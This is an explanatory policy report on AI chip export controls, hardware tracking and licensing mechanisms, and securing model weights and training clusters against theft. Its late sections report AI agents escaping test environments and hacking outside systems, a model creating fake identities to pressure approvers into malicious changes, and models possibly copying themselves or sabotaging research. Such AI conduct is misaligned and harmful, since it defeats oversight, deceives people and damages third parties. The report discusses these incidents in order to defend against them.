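Chipmakers have also questioned whether the mechanisms would work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said that Nvidia's staff had privately told him they could of course meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). Foster has an interest in the bill, and Nvidia put nothing in writing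 and did not respond to requests for confirmation. Nvidia's own software is better evidence that tracking works for cooperative customers, though the association could still be right about uncooperative ones.

Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports a September finding by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, that signal-based checks were the cheapest option. This is plausible because a server can query a chip every hour for almost nothing, while each inspection requires a trip.

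### Chips that need permission to run

A location check leaves people to decide what to do next. More ambitious designs would have the chip enforce a rule itself. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, proposed that a protected part of each chip check for a valid operating licence and block the chip if it found none.

The licence would be a short digital document that names one chip and an expiry date. A government, or a manufacturer acting for it, would sign the document so that nobody could alter it. The owner would load it onto the chip, which could check the signature without an internet connection and then run until the expiry date. A smuggler could use a chip until its current licence ran out, but should not be able to get a new licence.

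A shorter licence reduces how much computation smuggled chips can do before it expires. At their theoretical peak, 1,000 smuggled H100s with 90 days left on their licences could perform about 7.7 × 10²⁴ operations at 16-bit precision, more than twice what it took to train DeepSeek-V3. With 30 days left, they could perform 2.6 × 10²⁴, slightly less than that training run needed. But shorter licences also leave honest owners more exposed to mistakes or outages at the office that issues renewals. A data centre with 30-day licences would need twelve or thirteen successful renewals a year for every chip.

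Foster intends to introduce a bill in 2027. According to Infobae, it would require licences for operating advanced processors, and each chip would have to verify its licence before connecting.

Another approach lets the chip run freely but limits how many other chips it can work with. In a 2024 study of hardware-enabled governance, RAND, an American research institute, called one version a "fixed set". Chips in a set identify one another and exchange data at full speed, but their links to any other chip are slow.

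This could hinder training because chips that train a model together must keep sharing updates. Suppose two groups of chips each train a copy of a model with 100 billion weights, stored at two bytes each. After every step, each group has to send about 200 gigabytes:

At 50 gigabytes a second: 200 ÷ 50 = 4 seconds a step

At 0.1 gigabytes a second: 200 ÷ 0.1 = 2,000 seconds a step

Over 100,000 steps, the fast link adds under five days and the slow one adds more than six years. Answering users requires sending much less data, since a page of text is a few kilobytes. A buyer could therefore run finished models on thousands of separate sets but struggle to train a large one across them. Each set would still need to be big enough to run the largest models customers want, and those models keep growing. Developers would also have a strong incentive to find training methods that share updates less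 often.

A third design produces evidence instead of enforcing a limit. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a RAND study by Baker, Kulp and colleagues, considers chips that log traces of their work for confidential analysis. With such logs, a developer might prove how many operations a training run took without revealing the model. Signed records from every chip could also help show how much computing a customer rents across all cloud companies, which no single company can see. The records would cover only declared chips, so they would miss a hidden cluster.

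The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, would combine these functions. James Petrie, Onni Aarne and colleagues described it in a series of papers in 2025. A secure processor beside each AI chip, inside a tamper-resistant enclosure, would check that the chip's work followed agreed rules. Governments could update the rules without replacing the hardware. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that adding location checks to a finished FlexHEG would take less than a year. It also notes that a strong enough FlexHEG would make location checks unnecessary, because governments could trust the rules to hold wherever the chip was.

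| Design | What exists | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Location check by signal delay | Keys in recent chips; tracking software that the owner controls | A network of trusted servers; firmware that makes the check automatic |
| Time-limited licence | Chip keys and signed firmware | A licence check that resists the chip's owner; an office to issue licences |
| Limit on linking chips | Chips that can identify themselves | A way to enforce the limit on every fast connection |
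| Signed record of use | Secure start-up; a protected mode that hides data from the machine's operator | A reliable way to turn logs into proof of what the chip did |
| FlexHEG | Designs | A finished product that outsiders have tested |

According to both verification studies, the security features of today's chips probably would not withstand a determined owner, so the stronger designs may require new chips. This weakness matters less for a location check aimed at ordinary resellers than for a treaty between rival governments, because each government could have a national laboratory try to break the security of the other's chips.

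### Is a location check a backdoor?

The most common objection to these mechanisms is that hackers would exploit them. Nvidia said in August 2025 that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", according to Export Compliance Daily (2025). A kill switch lets someone disable a device remotely, and a backdoor is a hidden way into it. Nvidia argued that both would give attackers a way in, and that no secret backdoor could be good.

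The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law, which opposes the Chip Security Act, compares it to the Clipper chip, an encryption chip with built-in access for officials that the US government promoted in the 1990s. The government repeatedly said the chip was secure, but a researcher at AT&T found a major flaw in 1994, and only one commercial phone ever used the chip.

The comparison with the Clipper chip, which gave officials a way to read private conversations, fits some designs better than others. A location check only requires the chip to sign a random number. This reveals the chip's identity and approximate distance but none of the customer's data, and it gives nobody control over the chip. The check needn't be secret either, since customers can read the code of the Fleet Intelligence program that runs on their servers. But new code can contain mistakes, and a list of every advanced chip's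 location would be valuable to a thief or a foreign military.

Licences are harder to defend. Anyone who stole the signing key could issue licences for smuggled chips, and anyone who blocked renewals could shut down lawful data centres when their licences expired. The US government could also block renewals in a dispute with an ally. A regulator could reduce the danger by slowing chips down before stopping them, having more than one office issue renewals, and allowing a grace period, but all of these measures would also give smugglers more time.

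Trade groups argue that compulsory tracking would lead foreign customers to buy elsewhere and give Chinese companies more of the world market. Executives quoted in Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill* say it would discourage export deals. On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking when it summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China. Nvidia denied that the chip had a backdoor.

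That episode shows that even a proposal can hurt sales. But the Chinese government also wants its companies to buy Chinese chips, so its suspicion is a poor guide to how a bank in Thailand would react. Malaysia's government has asked for more information about chips on its territory. And Nvidia now makes foreign neoclouds install tracking software, which it probably wouldn't do if it expected to lose them as customers. The trade groups have a stronger case against kill switches, because a foreign government might accept an American company knowing where the chips are but refuse to let the US government turn them off.

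In return, Huizenga's text requires the Secretary to consider recommending looser export controls for products that include security mechanisms. The Secretary could also waive requirements that unduly burden American companies, but would have to show that foreign chips are available in sufficient volume and that existing powers have not solved the problem.

ASF and GeoComply's *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls* argues that smugglers depend on exporters being unable to compare a chip's declared destination with its real location. GeoComply sells location checks and would profit if they were required, but the Super Micro case supports the argument. The dummy servers in that case went undetected in a complete count, but they could not have answered a signed challenge. According to Infobae, Nvidia told MIT Technology Review in October that known diversion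 was insignificant compared with the computing capacity China already had. Epoch AI's central estimate, which includes undetected smuggling, is that smuggled chips provide about a third of China's AI compute.

Chips already abroad limit what any of these mechanisms can do. A firmware update could add a location check if the owner agreed to install it, but smugglers would not agree. Huizenga's text would cover an old chip only if someone shipped or transferred it again. The several hundred thousand chips that smugglers have probably moved to China would keep working until they broke down or became too slow to be worth the electricity.

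## How can a training cluster be protected against hackers?

The owner of a training cluster can protect it against hackers by isolating the machines that hold its models, limiting who can use them, and capping how fast data can leave. These measures should stop most criminals if they are done well. But *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) concluded that no company could yet stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Location checks don't help against hackers, who can use a chip or copy a model without moving any hardware.

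### What could an intruder take?

A model's weights are usually the most valuable target. RAND cites reports that GPT-4 cost $78 million to train and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. Running a finished model cost an estimated half a cent per 750 words or so. Someone with a stolen copy could therefore generate nearly 12 trillion words for what it cost to train GPT-4. The thief would also need the model's architecture, but might be able to work it out from the weights.

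Chip controls do little to stop someone from running a stolen model, because that takes few chips. A model of one terabyte (a trillion bytes) fits in the memory of 16 H100s, which hold 80 gigabytes each. The threshold in the remote access rule is 758 H100s, so a company from a restricted country could normally rent 16 without anyone needing a licence under that rule. The controls would still hinder the company if it wanted to serve millions of users or train a successor, because both take many more chips.

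A theft of weights is also permanent, because nobody can recall a copied file the way a provider can end a rental. By 2024, RAND had counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time had leaked irreversibly.

An intruder can also steal computing time. With a customer's login, a barred company could run its own work on chips that the provider thinks an approved customer is using. Large thefts are hard to hide because someone is billed for the time, and 758 H100s at $2.80 an hour each cost about $357,000 a week. Smaller jobs are more likely to go unnoticed, but spending limits, alerts for unusual workloads and prompt cancellation of unused logins make them harder to get away with.

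On a shared cluster, the intruder may also reach other customers' data, such as medical records used for training, users' prompts or unreleased models.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed more than 30 experts and listed 38 ways to steal model weights, from cracking passwords to bribery and armed break-ins. It then defined five security levels based on the kind of attacker each should withstand. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

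| Level | Attackers | Main measures added |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and mass attacks aimed at nobody in particular | Multifactor login, access logs, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers; a log of every sensitive action; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Access only through software that makes copying difficult; approval by several people; constant testing; two independent layers of defence |
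| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage; hardware limits on outgoing data; encrypted computation; four layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network for stored weights; protection equal to that for top secret information; eight layers |

The measures have to be broad because an attacker needs only one way in. Better software doesn't stop a bribed employee, and protecting one copy of the weights doesn't help if an attacker can steal a forgotten second copy.

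The security levels are based on expert judgement, and the experts agreed much more about the lower ones. Their views on the highest levels ranged from thinking SL3 measures would stop anyone to thinking nothing would seriously hinder a determined state. A company that meets the SL4 list has therefore done what many specialists recommend, but nobody has measured how often such a cluster would withstand an attack.

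AI may also be giving weaker attackers abilities that RAND associated with states, such as access to large numbers of flaws that software makers don't know about. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says Astra, a model the company began releasing in September, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step, if it has the right tools and access. During testing it found two such flaws and combined them, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). If a criminal group obtained a similar model, SL3 might no longer be enough against criminals. Defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws first, which is one reason OpenAI gave selected organisations early access.

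### What have developers built since 2024?

The most detailed plan for the top level, SL5, is *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft from March 2026. It assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. They wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that works with security staff from AI companies. The group wants developers to be able to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to do so, and wants this to be possible by 2028 or 2029. This first version concentrates on what takes years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and trained staff.

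The plan centres on a "weight enclave", a group of machines in a single building that hold the model's weights and run only approved, signed software. A larger research network surrounds the enclave and is also cut off from the internet. The enclave's outgoing connection is deliberately too slow for a thief to copy the model out in any useful time. The plan leaves open whether a private company can vet its employees well enough without government help, and whether anyone can secure a long-distance link against a state.

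RAND has since applied its method to training techniques in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), which lists 44 ways to steal them and proposes another five security levels. An employee can give away a technique in a short conversation, so limits on outgoing data do little to protect it. A thief who steals a technique still needs a training cluster, unlike one who steals weights, but may need fewer chips.

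Developers published goals and descriptions of their security in 2026, but few details that outsiders could check. OpenAI said it was monitoring Astra for risky actions wherever the model worked as an agent, including in training and tests, and could interrupt it. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* reports that the company had begun two "moonshot" research projects by 2 April. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a summary of Anthropic's safety policy, says such projects are meant to achieve unprecedented information security. It also says that Anthropic may be unable to meet the policy's higher requirements alone, and cites RAND's judgement that strong protection against states was "currently not possible".

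Anthropic removed some details of its current protections from the public roadmap to avoid helping attackers. That is reasonable, but it means customers and governments have to take the company's word for them. In *Security*, a talk about data centres and model weights, the speaker could only estimate how secure companies were, because none of this information was public. The speaker also said that some weights were still on researchers' laptops. By RAND's criteria, a company that allows this has not reached SL2.

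### Separating customers and protecting the controllers

A provider separates the customers who share a cluster by giving them different servers or putting strict software barriers between them. It also sets up the network so that one customer's machines can't contact another's. These measures stop an intruder who breaks into one customer's account from moving on to the others, but they don't protect the customer whose account was broken into.

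Renting out whole servers separates customers better than dividing each server into virtual machines, because two customers never use the same server at once. But customers may still use the same server one after another, so the provider has to erase everything the previous customer left behind, including any changes to the firmware.

Each server also has a management controller, a small separate computer that technicians use to restart the machine or reinstall its software remotely. It works even when the main processors are off. An intruder who takes it over can control the server from below the operating system, and may keep that control even after technicians completely reinstall the operating system.

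Providers can put the controllers on a network that neither customers nor the internet can reach. They can also accept only firmware signed by the manufacturer, and check the firmware before each new rental. These measures protect against outside hackers and against a previous tenant who tampered with the machine. They don't stop a dishonest technician, who needs access to the controllers for work.

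### Encrypted computation and two-person approval

Encryption protects a stored file well, but a chip has to decrypt a model's weights to use them. OpenAI's older post *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* explains that weights are harder to protect than other valuable software because they must be online and readable for researchers to work with them.

Confidential computing reduces the exposure of data during processing. The data arrive encrypted, the chip decrypts them only inside a protected area, and it encrypts the results before they leave. Someone who has taken over the rest of the server sees only encrypted data. The data's owner can use attestation to check the chip before sending it the decryption key.

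RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was the next important step, although it wasn't ready for regular use in mid-2024. Two years later, Thiergart and colleagues still found gaps. Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on a protected area in the server's main processor to isolate memory and check code, so a flaw there could expose the weights. Vendors also don't claim that their commercial products resist physical attacks on the chip. And an attacker might leak data by combining several approved operations. Chipmakers could fix some of these gaps, but new hardware features take years to develop.

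Two-person approval helps protect against insiders by requiring a second authorised person to agree before anyone copies weights or changes who has access to them. A bribed employee or a thief with one stolen login then can't act alone. Swipe Insight's *OpenAI Unveils Security Architecture for Frontier AI Model Training* lists approval by several people among OpenAI's protections, along with a rule limiting outgoing traffic to predefined destinations.

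The rule fails if the second person approves without checking or is not a real person. The UK AI Security Institute said that Anthropic's Mythos model had created fake online identities to pressure people into approving malicious changes to an open-source project, according to a news report reposted by Rep. Lieu's office (2026). Approvers at an AI company should therefore have to prove their identity with something harder to fake than an online account, such as a physical security key issued in person.

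RAND's experts disagreed sharply about how many people should have access to a model's weights. Some wanted a few dozen at most, while others thought that limit unnecessary or unworkable. Better software can ease the conflict by letting hundreds of researchers query or adjust a model without being able to copy it.

### How long does it take to copy a model?

A limit on outgoing data works even if the other defences have failed. One terabyte is 8 × 10¹² bits, so the time needed to send a one-terabyte model depends on the connection:

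At 10 gigabits a second: 8 × 10¹² ÷ 10¹⁰ = 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes

At 1 megabit a second: 8 × 10¹² ÷ 10⁶ = 8,000,000 seconds, or about 93 days

The thief may copy the whole model over the faster connection before anyone responds to the alarm, whereas the slower connection gives the owner three months to notice the theft and disconnect it. The limit on connection speed should be built into the hardware, because an intruder who controls the software could switch off a software limit.

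The limit on outgoing data also has to apply to all the exits combined, because ten separate one-megabit-per-second connections would release the model in a little over nine days. A thief might also accept a lower-quality copy that stores each weight in a quarter of the usual number of bits, which would cut the time over a single connection from 93 days to 23.

Whether a cluster can operate under such a limit depends on what it is used for. A connection of one megabit per second carries 125,000 bytes, or roughly 20,000 English words, each second, which could supply answers to 1,000 researchers at 20 words a second each. A public service answering a million people at once would need about a thousand times that capacity, and at that speed hackers could copy out a one-terabyte model in a little over two hours.

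This may explain why RAND's experts disagreed so much about the measure. Some said it would be extremely useful and cause little disruption, which fits a training cluster used by a company's own staff. Others said it would be ineffective and badly disrupt legitimate work, which fits a popular chatbot.

A public service has to rely more on a narrow interface that returns answers but never the model's weights. A customer can still collect many answers and train another model to imitate them. A cap on outgoing data barely hinders this, because customers pay for those answers. RAND suggests limiting the number of questions from each account.

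The limit also makes it difficult to train a model across several sites. In the earlier example of a model with 100 billion weights, each group of chips had to send 200 gigabytes after every step. Sending that much at one megabit a second would take more than 18 days. Thiergart and colleagues would require companies to move such large amounts of data on encrypted disks, and concede that training across distant sites may then be infeasible.

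### What have export rules required?

The AI Diffusion Rule would have written several of these defences into export law. A company that wanted a standing authorisation to receive chips at its data centres would have had to meet security conditions, printed in AGORA. Among other things, it had to:

- meet FedRAMP High, the strictest US government standard for cloud services that handle unclassified data, and have an accredited assessor confirm this every year;
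- keep the weights of controlled models on machines that no other organisation used;
- limit each interface to the weights to the output its purpose required, and monitor that output;
- vet everyone with unescorted access and run a programme to detect insider threats;
- have guards on patrol at all hours, or an alarm system with a 15-minute response.

The rule set a stricter condition for any interface fast enough to release a model within six months. The operator could then offer access only through a narrow, carefully reviewed service, such as answering questions. For a one-terabyte model, the dividing line works out at about half a megabit a second:

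8 × 10¹² bits ÷ 15.8 million seconds ≈ 507,000 bits a second

The one-megabit connection described above would therefore have needed the stricter treatment, even though copying the model through it would take three months.

Of these conditions, RAND's criteria place dedicated machines at SL3 and FedRAMP High at SL4. But the rule did not expressly require encrypted computation or limits built into hardware, which are also SL4 measures. An approved data centre would have been well protected against criminals but somewhat less well protected against states.

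No operator ever had to prove that it met the security conditions, because BIS never enforced the rule. Holland & Knight note that the repeal in November 2026 removed both the data centre authorisation and the control on model weights, so the security conditions attached to each disappeared too.

The conditions of the chip approvals for G42 and Humain may include similar protections, because Morgan Lewis finds many of the Diffusion Rule's controls in the Trump administration's individual deals. But the conditions are unpublished, so outsiders can't tell whether they limit outgoing data or only require guards and reports.

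The two BIS rules of 2026 are mainly about customers, and screening customers doesn't keep out intruders. National Law Review's account of the remote access rule mentions no security standard for the cluster. BIS can still put security conditions in an individual licence.

The security gap is widest where no licence is needed. Suppose a data centre in Osaka orders 10,000 H100s and has no Chinese customers. Its supplier can ship the chips without a licence once it has enough information about the data centre's customers, and it doesn't have to ask how the site protects the models trained there. A company from a restricted country can't rent 758 of these chips, but it could gain more by stealing a model trained on all 10,000.

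Laws aimed at AI developers fill part of this gap. The European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide the most powerful general-purpose models to adequately protect the models and their physical infrastructure. California requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights. Neither law sets a numerical limit on outgoing data. A company that only rents out chips also may not count as a developer. A June 2026 policy proposal by Anthropic (2026) would define any theft of a covered model's weights as a "critical safety incident", even if no one had yet been harmed.

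BIS could close much of the gap without writing a new standard. It could make the old conditions part of its licences for large clusters and extend them to sites that now need no licence. But annual assessments and vetted staff cost money, so requiring them at every data centre would burden small operators most.

### When the attacker starts inside the cluster

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Agents are AI programs that carry out tasks by using other software. OpenAI's Astra model was not one of the agents that escaped, according to BusinessToday's *OpenAI puts new Astra model behind tougher safety guardrails* (2026).

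For the test, OpenAI had switched off the safeguards it uses for released products, Axios reports. This made the boundary around the test more important than usual, and that boundary failed. OpenAI learned of the attack a week after it happened, according to Fortune (2026).

That delay shows why a hardware limit on outgoing data is useful. The reports describe an attack on another company, not a theft of OpenAI's weights. But if an intruder had spent that week copying a one-terabyte model at one megabit per second, they could have taken about 76 gigabytes, less than 8 per cent of the model. At 10 gigabits per second, they could have copied the whole model 756 times.

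OpenAI responded by pausing some of its training for two weeks. CPO Magazine's *OpenAI Announces New Security Safeguards After Internal Model Crosses “Critical” Threshold* reports that the pause covered reinforcement learning for models intended for release, and that the company also expanded its monitoring. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI promised stronger containment at every stage of training. The company restarted its largest training run on 28 August but held back some smaller experiments.

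Meta disclosed a similar failure in August. A model under development had reached the internet and hacked another organisation's system because an independent testing company had set up the test environment incorrectly. OpenAI has said it will give its outside testers recommended security controls. A developer could also require a contractor to show, before receiving the model, that a program inside the test environment can't connect to anything outside it.

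In both cases, isolation depended on settings that people could get wrong, and it failed during testing, when developers deliberately try out dangerous abilities. Disconnecting the cables is more reliable than a software rule but less convenient. Many tests need downloads or outside services, and each exception made for them is a possible way out.

Most of the defences on RAND's list are meant to stop people from getting in or employees from taking something out. Thiergart and colleagues treat a model that tries to copy itself or sabotage research as another kind of insider. They expect the defences against state hackers to cover much of this threat, but their first draft contains no measures specific to it.

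## How can small buyers keep access to AI chips?

Governments can keep small buyers supplied with AI chips by exempting small orders from permits, giving some buyers priority in the queue, reserving part of the supply, or paying part of the bill. An exemption helps a startup that has the money and a willing seller but lacks the staff to apply for a permit. Priority helps a startup that is waiting behind other customers. Reserved capacity keeps larger companies from taking the whole supply, and a subsidy helps buyers who couldn't afford chips even if supply were plentiful. All four measures also give large companies a reason to pose as small buyers.

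### Exemptions for small orders

The AI Diffusion Rule would have let one buyer receive up to 26.9 million TPP (about 1,700 H100s) a year without a licence. The remote access rule removed that allowance, as Holland & Knight note. The new threshold of 12 million TPP doesn't replace the allowance, because it counts what restricted-country companies can use rather than what a buyer receives. A small buyer under the threshold still needs any licence required for another reason.

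Suppose a startup in Kuala Lumpur with no Chinese customers wants 64 H100s, or about 1 million TPP. Under the Diffusion Rule, it could have bought 26 times as many chips without a licence. Now its supplier needs a licence for even one server, because Malaysia is one of the five newly listed countries. The exception WilmerHale describes is for American-owned recipients, not for small orders.

Under the Diffusion Rule, a university in Poland would have needed a licence or a special status to place a large order, because the rule did not count Poland among the closest allies. Under the 2026 rule, the university can buy any number of chips without either, provided that it doesn't rent them to companies from restricted countries and can answer its supplier's questions.

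BIS could restore an allowance for the five listed countries, but it would have to decide how high to set the limit. If the limit is high, a large buyer can get around it by dividing its order among a few front companies. Lowering the limit makes this harder but requires more honest buyers to apply for licenses. The table shows how many front companies a smuggler would need to collect 10,000 H100s in a year.

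| Yearly allowance for each buyer | Front companies needed | Smallest honest buyer who must apply |
|---|---|---|
| 8 H100s | 1,250 | A team buying a second server |
| 64 H100s | 157 | A startup buying nine servers |
| 757 H100s (just under 12 million TPP) | 14 | A cloud company buying 95 servers |
| 1,699 H100s (the Diffusion Rule's allowance) | 6 | A cloud company buying 213 servers |

Even with a low limit, splitting purchases among front companies would still be profitable at recent prices. An allowance equivalent to 64 H100s would cover two B300 servers. If a smuggler bought each server for $600,000 and sold it in China for $2.8 million, one front company would earn $4.4 million a year before expenses, far more than it costs to set up. All buyers under the same control would therefore have to share one allowance, and officials would have to find out who controlled each buyer.

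The new threshold is harder to evade by splitting purchases because it is based on how many chips users can access. If fourteen companies each bought 700 H100s for a site in Japan and one Chinese customer rented them all, the total would be 9,800, the same as if a single company had bought them.

Licensing also takes time. BIS estimates that the paperwork for one application takes 29.7 minutes, which can only cover filling in the form. The estimate doesn't include finding out who owns a customer, paying a lawyer, or waiting for a decision while a competitor in a country without the requirement is already using its chips.

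### The GAIN AI Act: American buyers first

The Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence Act, or GAIN AI Act, was meant to give American buyers of advanced chips priority over some foreign buyers. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, submitted it in September 2025 as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Under the text in the Congressional Record (*GAIN AI Act of 2025*), a company that wanted a licence to sell advanced chips to an embargoed country, or to a country hosting an embargoed country's military or intelligence facility, would have had to certify that Americans had been able to buy them first.

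Suppose Nvidia agreed to sell 10,000 chips to a company in Shanghai. It would have had to publish its intention, the price and the quantity on a government portal, then wait at least 15 business days. Any American buyer could ask for all the chips or only some of them, on the same terms apart from quantity, and Nvidia would have had to prefer that buyer. Nvidia would also have had to certify that:

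- it had no backlog of American requests for the same or a comparable chip;
- it could not foresee that the sale would cause a backlog or reduce production for American buyers;
- it was not offering foreigners better prices or terms than Americans.

Without these certifications, BIS would have had to refuse the licence. The bill set no fixed share for Americans, and a seller with no American orders waiting could have exported everything. The American Action Forum, a policy institute that opposed the bill, nevertheless calls the certification requirement a domestic quota in *The GAIN AI Act in Context*.

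The bill mentioned small businesses, startups and universities only in its statement of aims. Its operative clauses referred to "United States persons", so Microsoft would have had the same right as a laboratory with six employees. The bill did not specify who should come first if Microsoft asked for all 10,000 chips and the laboratory asked for eight. It left BIS to decide how to handle competing requests, but BIS had to allow small requests to be combined to match the whole lot.

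Some details would still have helped small buyers more than large ones. A laboratory that asked for eight chips could have paid the same price per chip that Nvidia had agreed to for 10,000. The portal would also have shown small buyers what others were paying. The American Action Forum lists opaque pricing among the reasons small buyers struggle to get chips.

The right took effect only when a seller decided to export to one of the named countries. If Nvidia sold nothing to China, American startups would have gained no right to buy anything. The right also did not cover a sale to a large buyer in France, even if that sale kept a startup in Ohio waiting.

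The Senate passed the defence bill, which included the GAIN AI Act, by 77 votes to 20 on 9 October 2025. The vote is weak evidence of support for the chip measure, because senators had put it in a package of uncontroversial amendments, according to Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment*. The House's version had no comparable measure, and negotiators dropped the GAIN AI Act that December after Nvidia and the White House opposed it.

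At a Senate hearing in December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that the best chips should go to American companies. Banks replied that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against his bill and that Huang had called it "detrimental" to the country. Huang had made that comment to reporters a year earlier, but he said he did not recall it and did not know the bill's details, Eastland reports.

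### Was there a shortage?

Banks and Warren's bill assumed that American buyers were waiting for chips that went to China, but its opponents denied this. CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness*, by the trade lawyer Thomas Howell, calls a shortage for American customers "a problem that does not exist". Howell quotes Nvidia's statement that it never deprives American customers to serve the rest of the world, and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, who said in July 2025 that there were more than enough chips for the next couple of years.

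Huang had given a different impression that summer, when he told investors that "the buzz is, everything is sold out" and that AI startups were scrambling for capacity. Nvidia later explained that chip sales and cloud rentals were separate matters, according to Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports*. The distinction is fair, but most small developers rent chips, so a shortage of rented chips still affects them.

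Gregory Allen, who also works at CSIS, disagrees with Howell. He told Transformer that demand for chips had far exceeded supply since 2022, so every chip sold to China would have left one fewer for other customers. Paul Triolo, a technology policy analyst, replied that a wait of several months may simply be how long it takes to get an advanced chip.

Large cloud companies reported a different constraint in October 2025. Amazon's chief executive said the bottleneck might be power and could later become chips. Microsoft's chief financial officer said her company had been short of space or power rather than chips. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* (2025) uses both statements against the bill and discloses that Amazon and Microsoft are donors. The statements are still good evidence, because the executives made them to investors, whom they may not lawfully mislead.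 But they describe two of Nvidia's largest customers, and a small company can still be waiting for its first chips when Microsoft has more than it can plug in.

The American Action Forum's explanation fits small buyers better. The Forum argues that most advanced chips go to a few giant cloud companies, and that high costs, opaque prices and long waits keep startups and universities from getting them. Priority over China would do little about high costs or opaque prices. But a chip shortage would also cause long waits, so this explanation doesn't rule one out.

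Prices also suggest that chips were not plentiful in 2026. An H100 rented for about $2.80 an hour in August, more than four years after Nvidia announced it. Its share of the server's power is about 1.3 kilowatts, which costs 13 cents an hour at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour. If old chips had been in surplus, competition should have pushed the rent much closer to the running cost. Buyers willing to pay that rent might still have got chips the same day, so the price doesn't show that anyone had to wait.

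The bill's supporters also had to show that exports to China made American buyers wait longer. Nvidia said that selling its weaker H20 chip there had no effect on its supply of other products. Brian McGrail of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supported the bill, answered that the H20 uses the same components and factories as better chips, which Nvidia could make for Americans instead. He is right if factory capacity was the limit. If Nvidia was selling H20s it had already made, stopping the sale would not have produced any new chips.

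In 2024, Nvidia earned 47 per cent of its revenue from the United States and 13 per cent from China. If all sales to China had gone to American buyers instead, those buyers would have received about 28 per cent more (13 ÷ 47). That is a rough upper limit on the benefit. Small buyers would have gained much less, because the largest companies could have claimed most of the extra supply.

Neither side had a count of American orders delayed by sales to China. It is reasonable to think that chips were scarce in general, but the claim that small American firms were waiting because of China is unproven. Buyers might have settled the question by describing their own waits, but none of the leading AI companies took a formal public position on the bill. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that campaigned for the bill, thinks they were afraid that Nvidia would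 fill their orders last. That is a guess from someone with an interest in the bill, though a small company would have more to fear from such treatment than a large one.

### What priority would cost

Critics argue that a right of first refusal discourages foreign buyers, who may spend months negotiating and then lose the chips to an American buyer. Brookings expects foreign buyers to offer less, and foreign chipmakers to use the published terms to undercut American ones. The portal would therefore help Nvidia's competitors as well as startups trying to find a fair price. Supporters might accept that drawback, since the bill was meant to make sales to China less attractive.

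Howell adds that licensing paperwork could slow deliveries to American as well as foreign customers. That seems likely for products held for the 15 days, but a chip already sold to an American buyer wouldn't need an export licence.

The weakest part of the bill was its definition of a backlog. In the Senate's version, a seller had a backlog if it couldn't meet a request within "commercially standard" lead times. The seller had to certify that it could not reasonably foresee a backlog in the 12 months after the sale. Brookings objects that regulators could second-guess an honest forecast. But the wording could also have favoured sellers. If every customer waits nine months, nine months may become the standard, and even a severe shortage would not count as a backlog.

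BIS has since adopted part of the idea without Congress. Under its January 2026 rule, anyone seeking case-by-case review to sell H200-class chips to China must certify that the sale will not delay existing or new American orders for any of the seller's advanced chips, allowing for normal lead times. This covers more products than the GAIN AI Act, which covered only orders for the same or similar chips. But sellers don't have to publish the proposed sale and Americans have no right to intervene, so a startup whose order is delayed must rely on BIS to notice.

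Banks's later bill, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would instead block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, according to Eastland. She mentions no right of first refusal. A ban might leave more chips for everyone else, but it would not give small American firms priority over large ones. By December 2026, Nvidia had stopped selling H200s to China, so there were also fewer chips to redirect.

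### Reserved and subsidised computing

Public programmes can provide computing time to small users without waiting for an export to China. The United States, India and the European Union have each tried a different mix of reserved machines and financial help.

The US National Science Foundation began a pilot of the National AI Research Resource in January 2024. Researchers and teachers apply for time on government supercomputers or for credits with private companies, and by autumn 2025 the pilot had served more than 400 research teams. Much of its capacity came from donations, including $20 million in cloud credits pledged by Microsoft, enough to rent about 815 H100s for a year at $2.80 per chip-hour. That would be generous for a few hundred university projects, but together those chips would barely exceed the 12 million TPP threshold.

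India relies more on subsidies. The government approved its AI mission in March 2024 with a budget of 10,372 crore rupees, then about $1.25 billion, and a target of 10,000 chips. Private providers own the chips, and the government pays up to 40 per cent of an approved user's bill. By late 2025, providers had offered about 38,000 chips at an average price to users of about 65 rupees, or roughly 75 cents, an hour. That is about a quarter of the world price for an H100, but the average covers chips of very different power, so the two prices aren't directly comparable.

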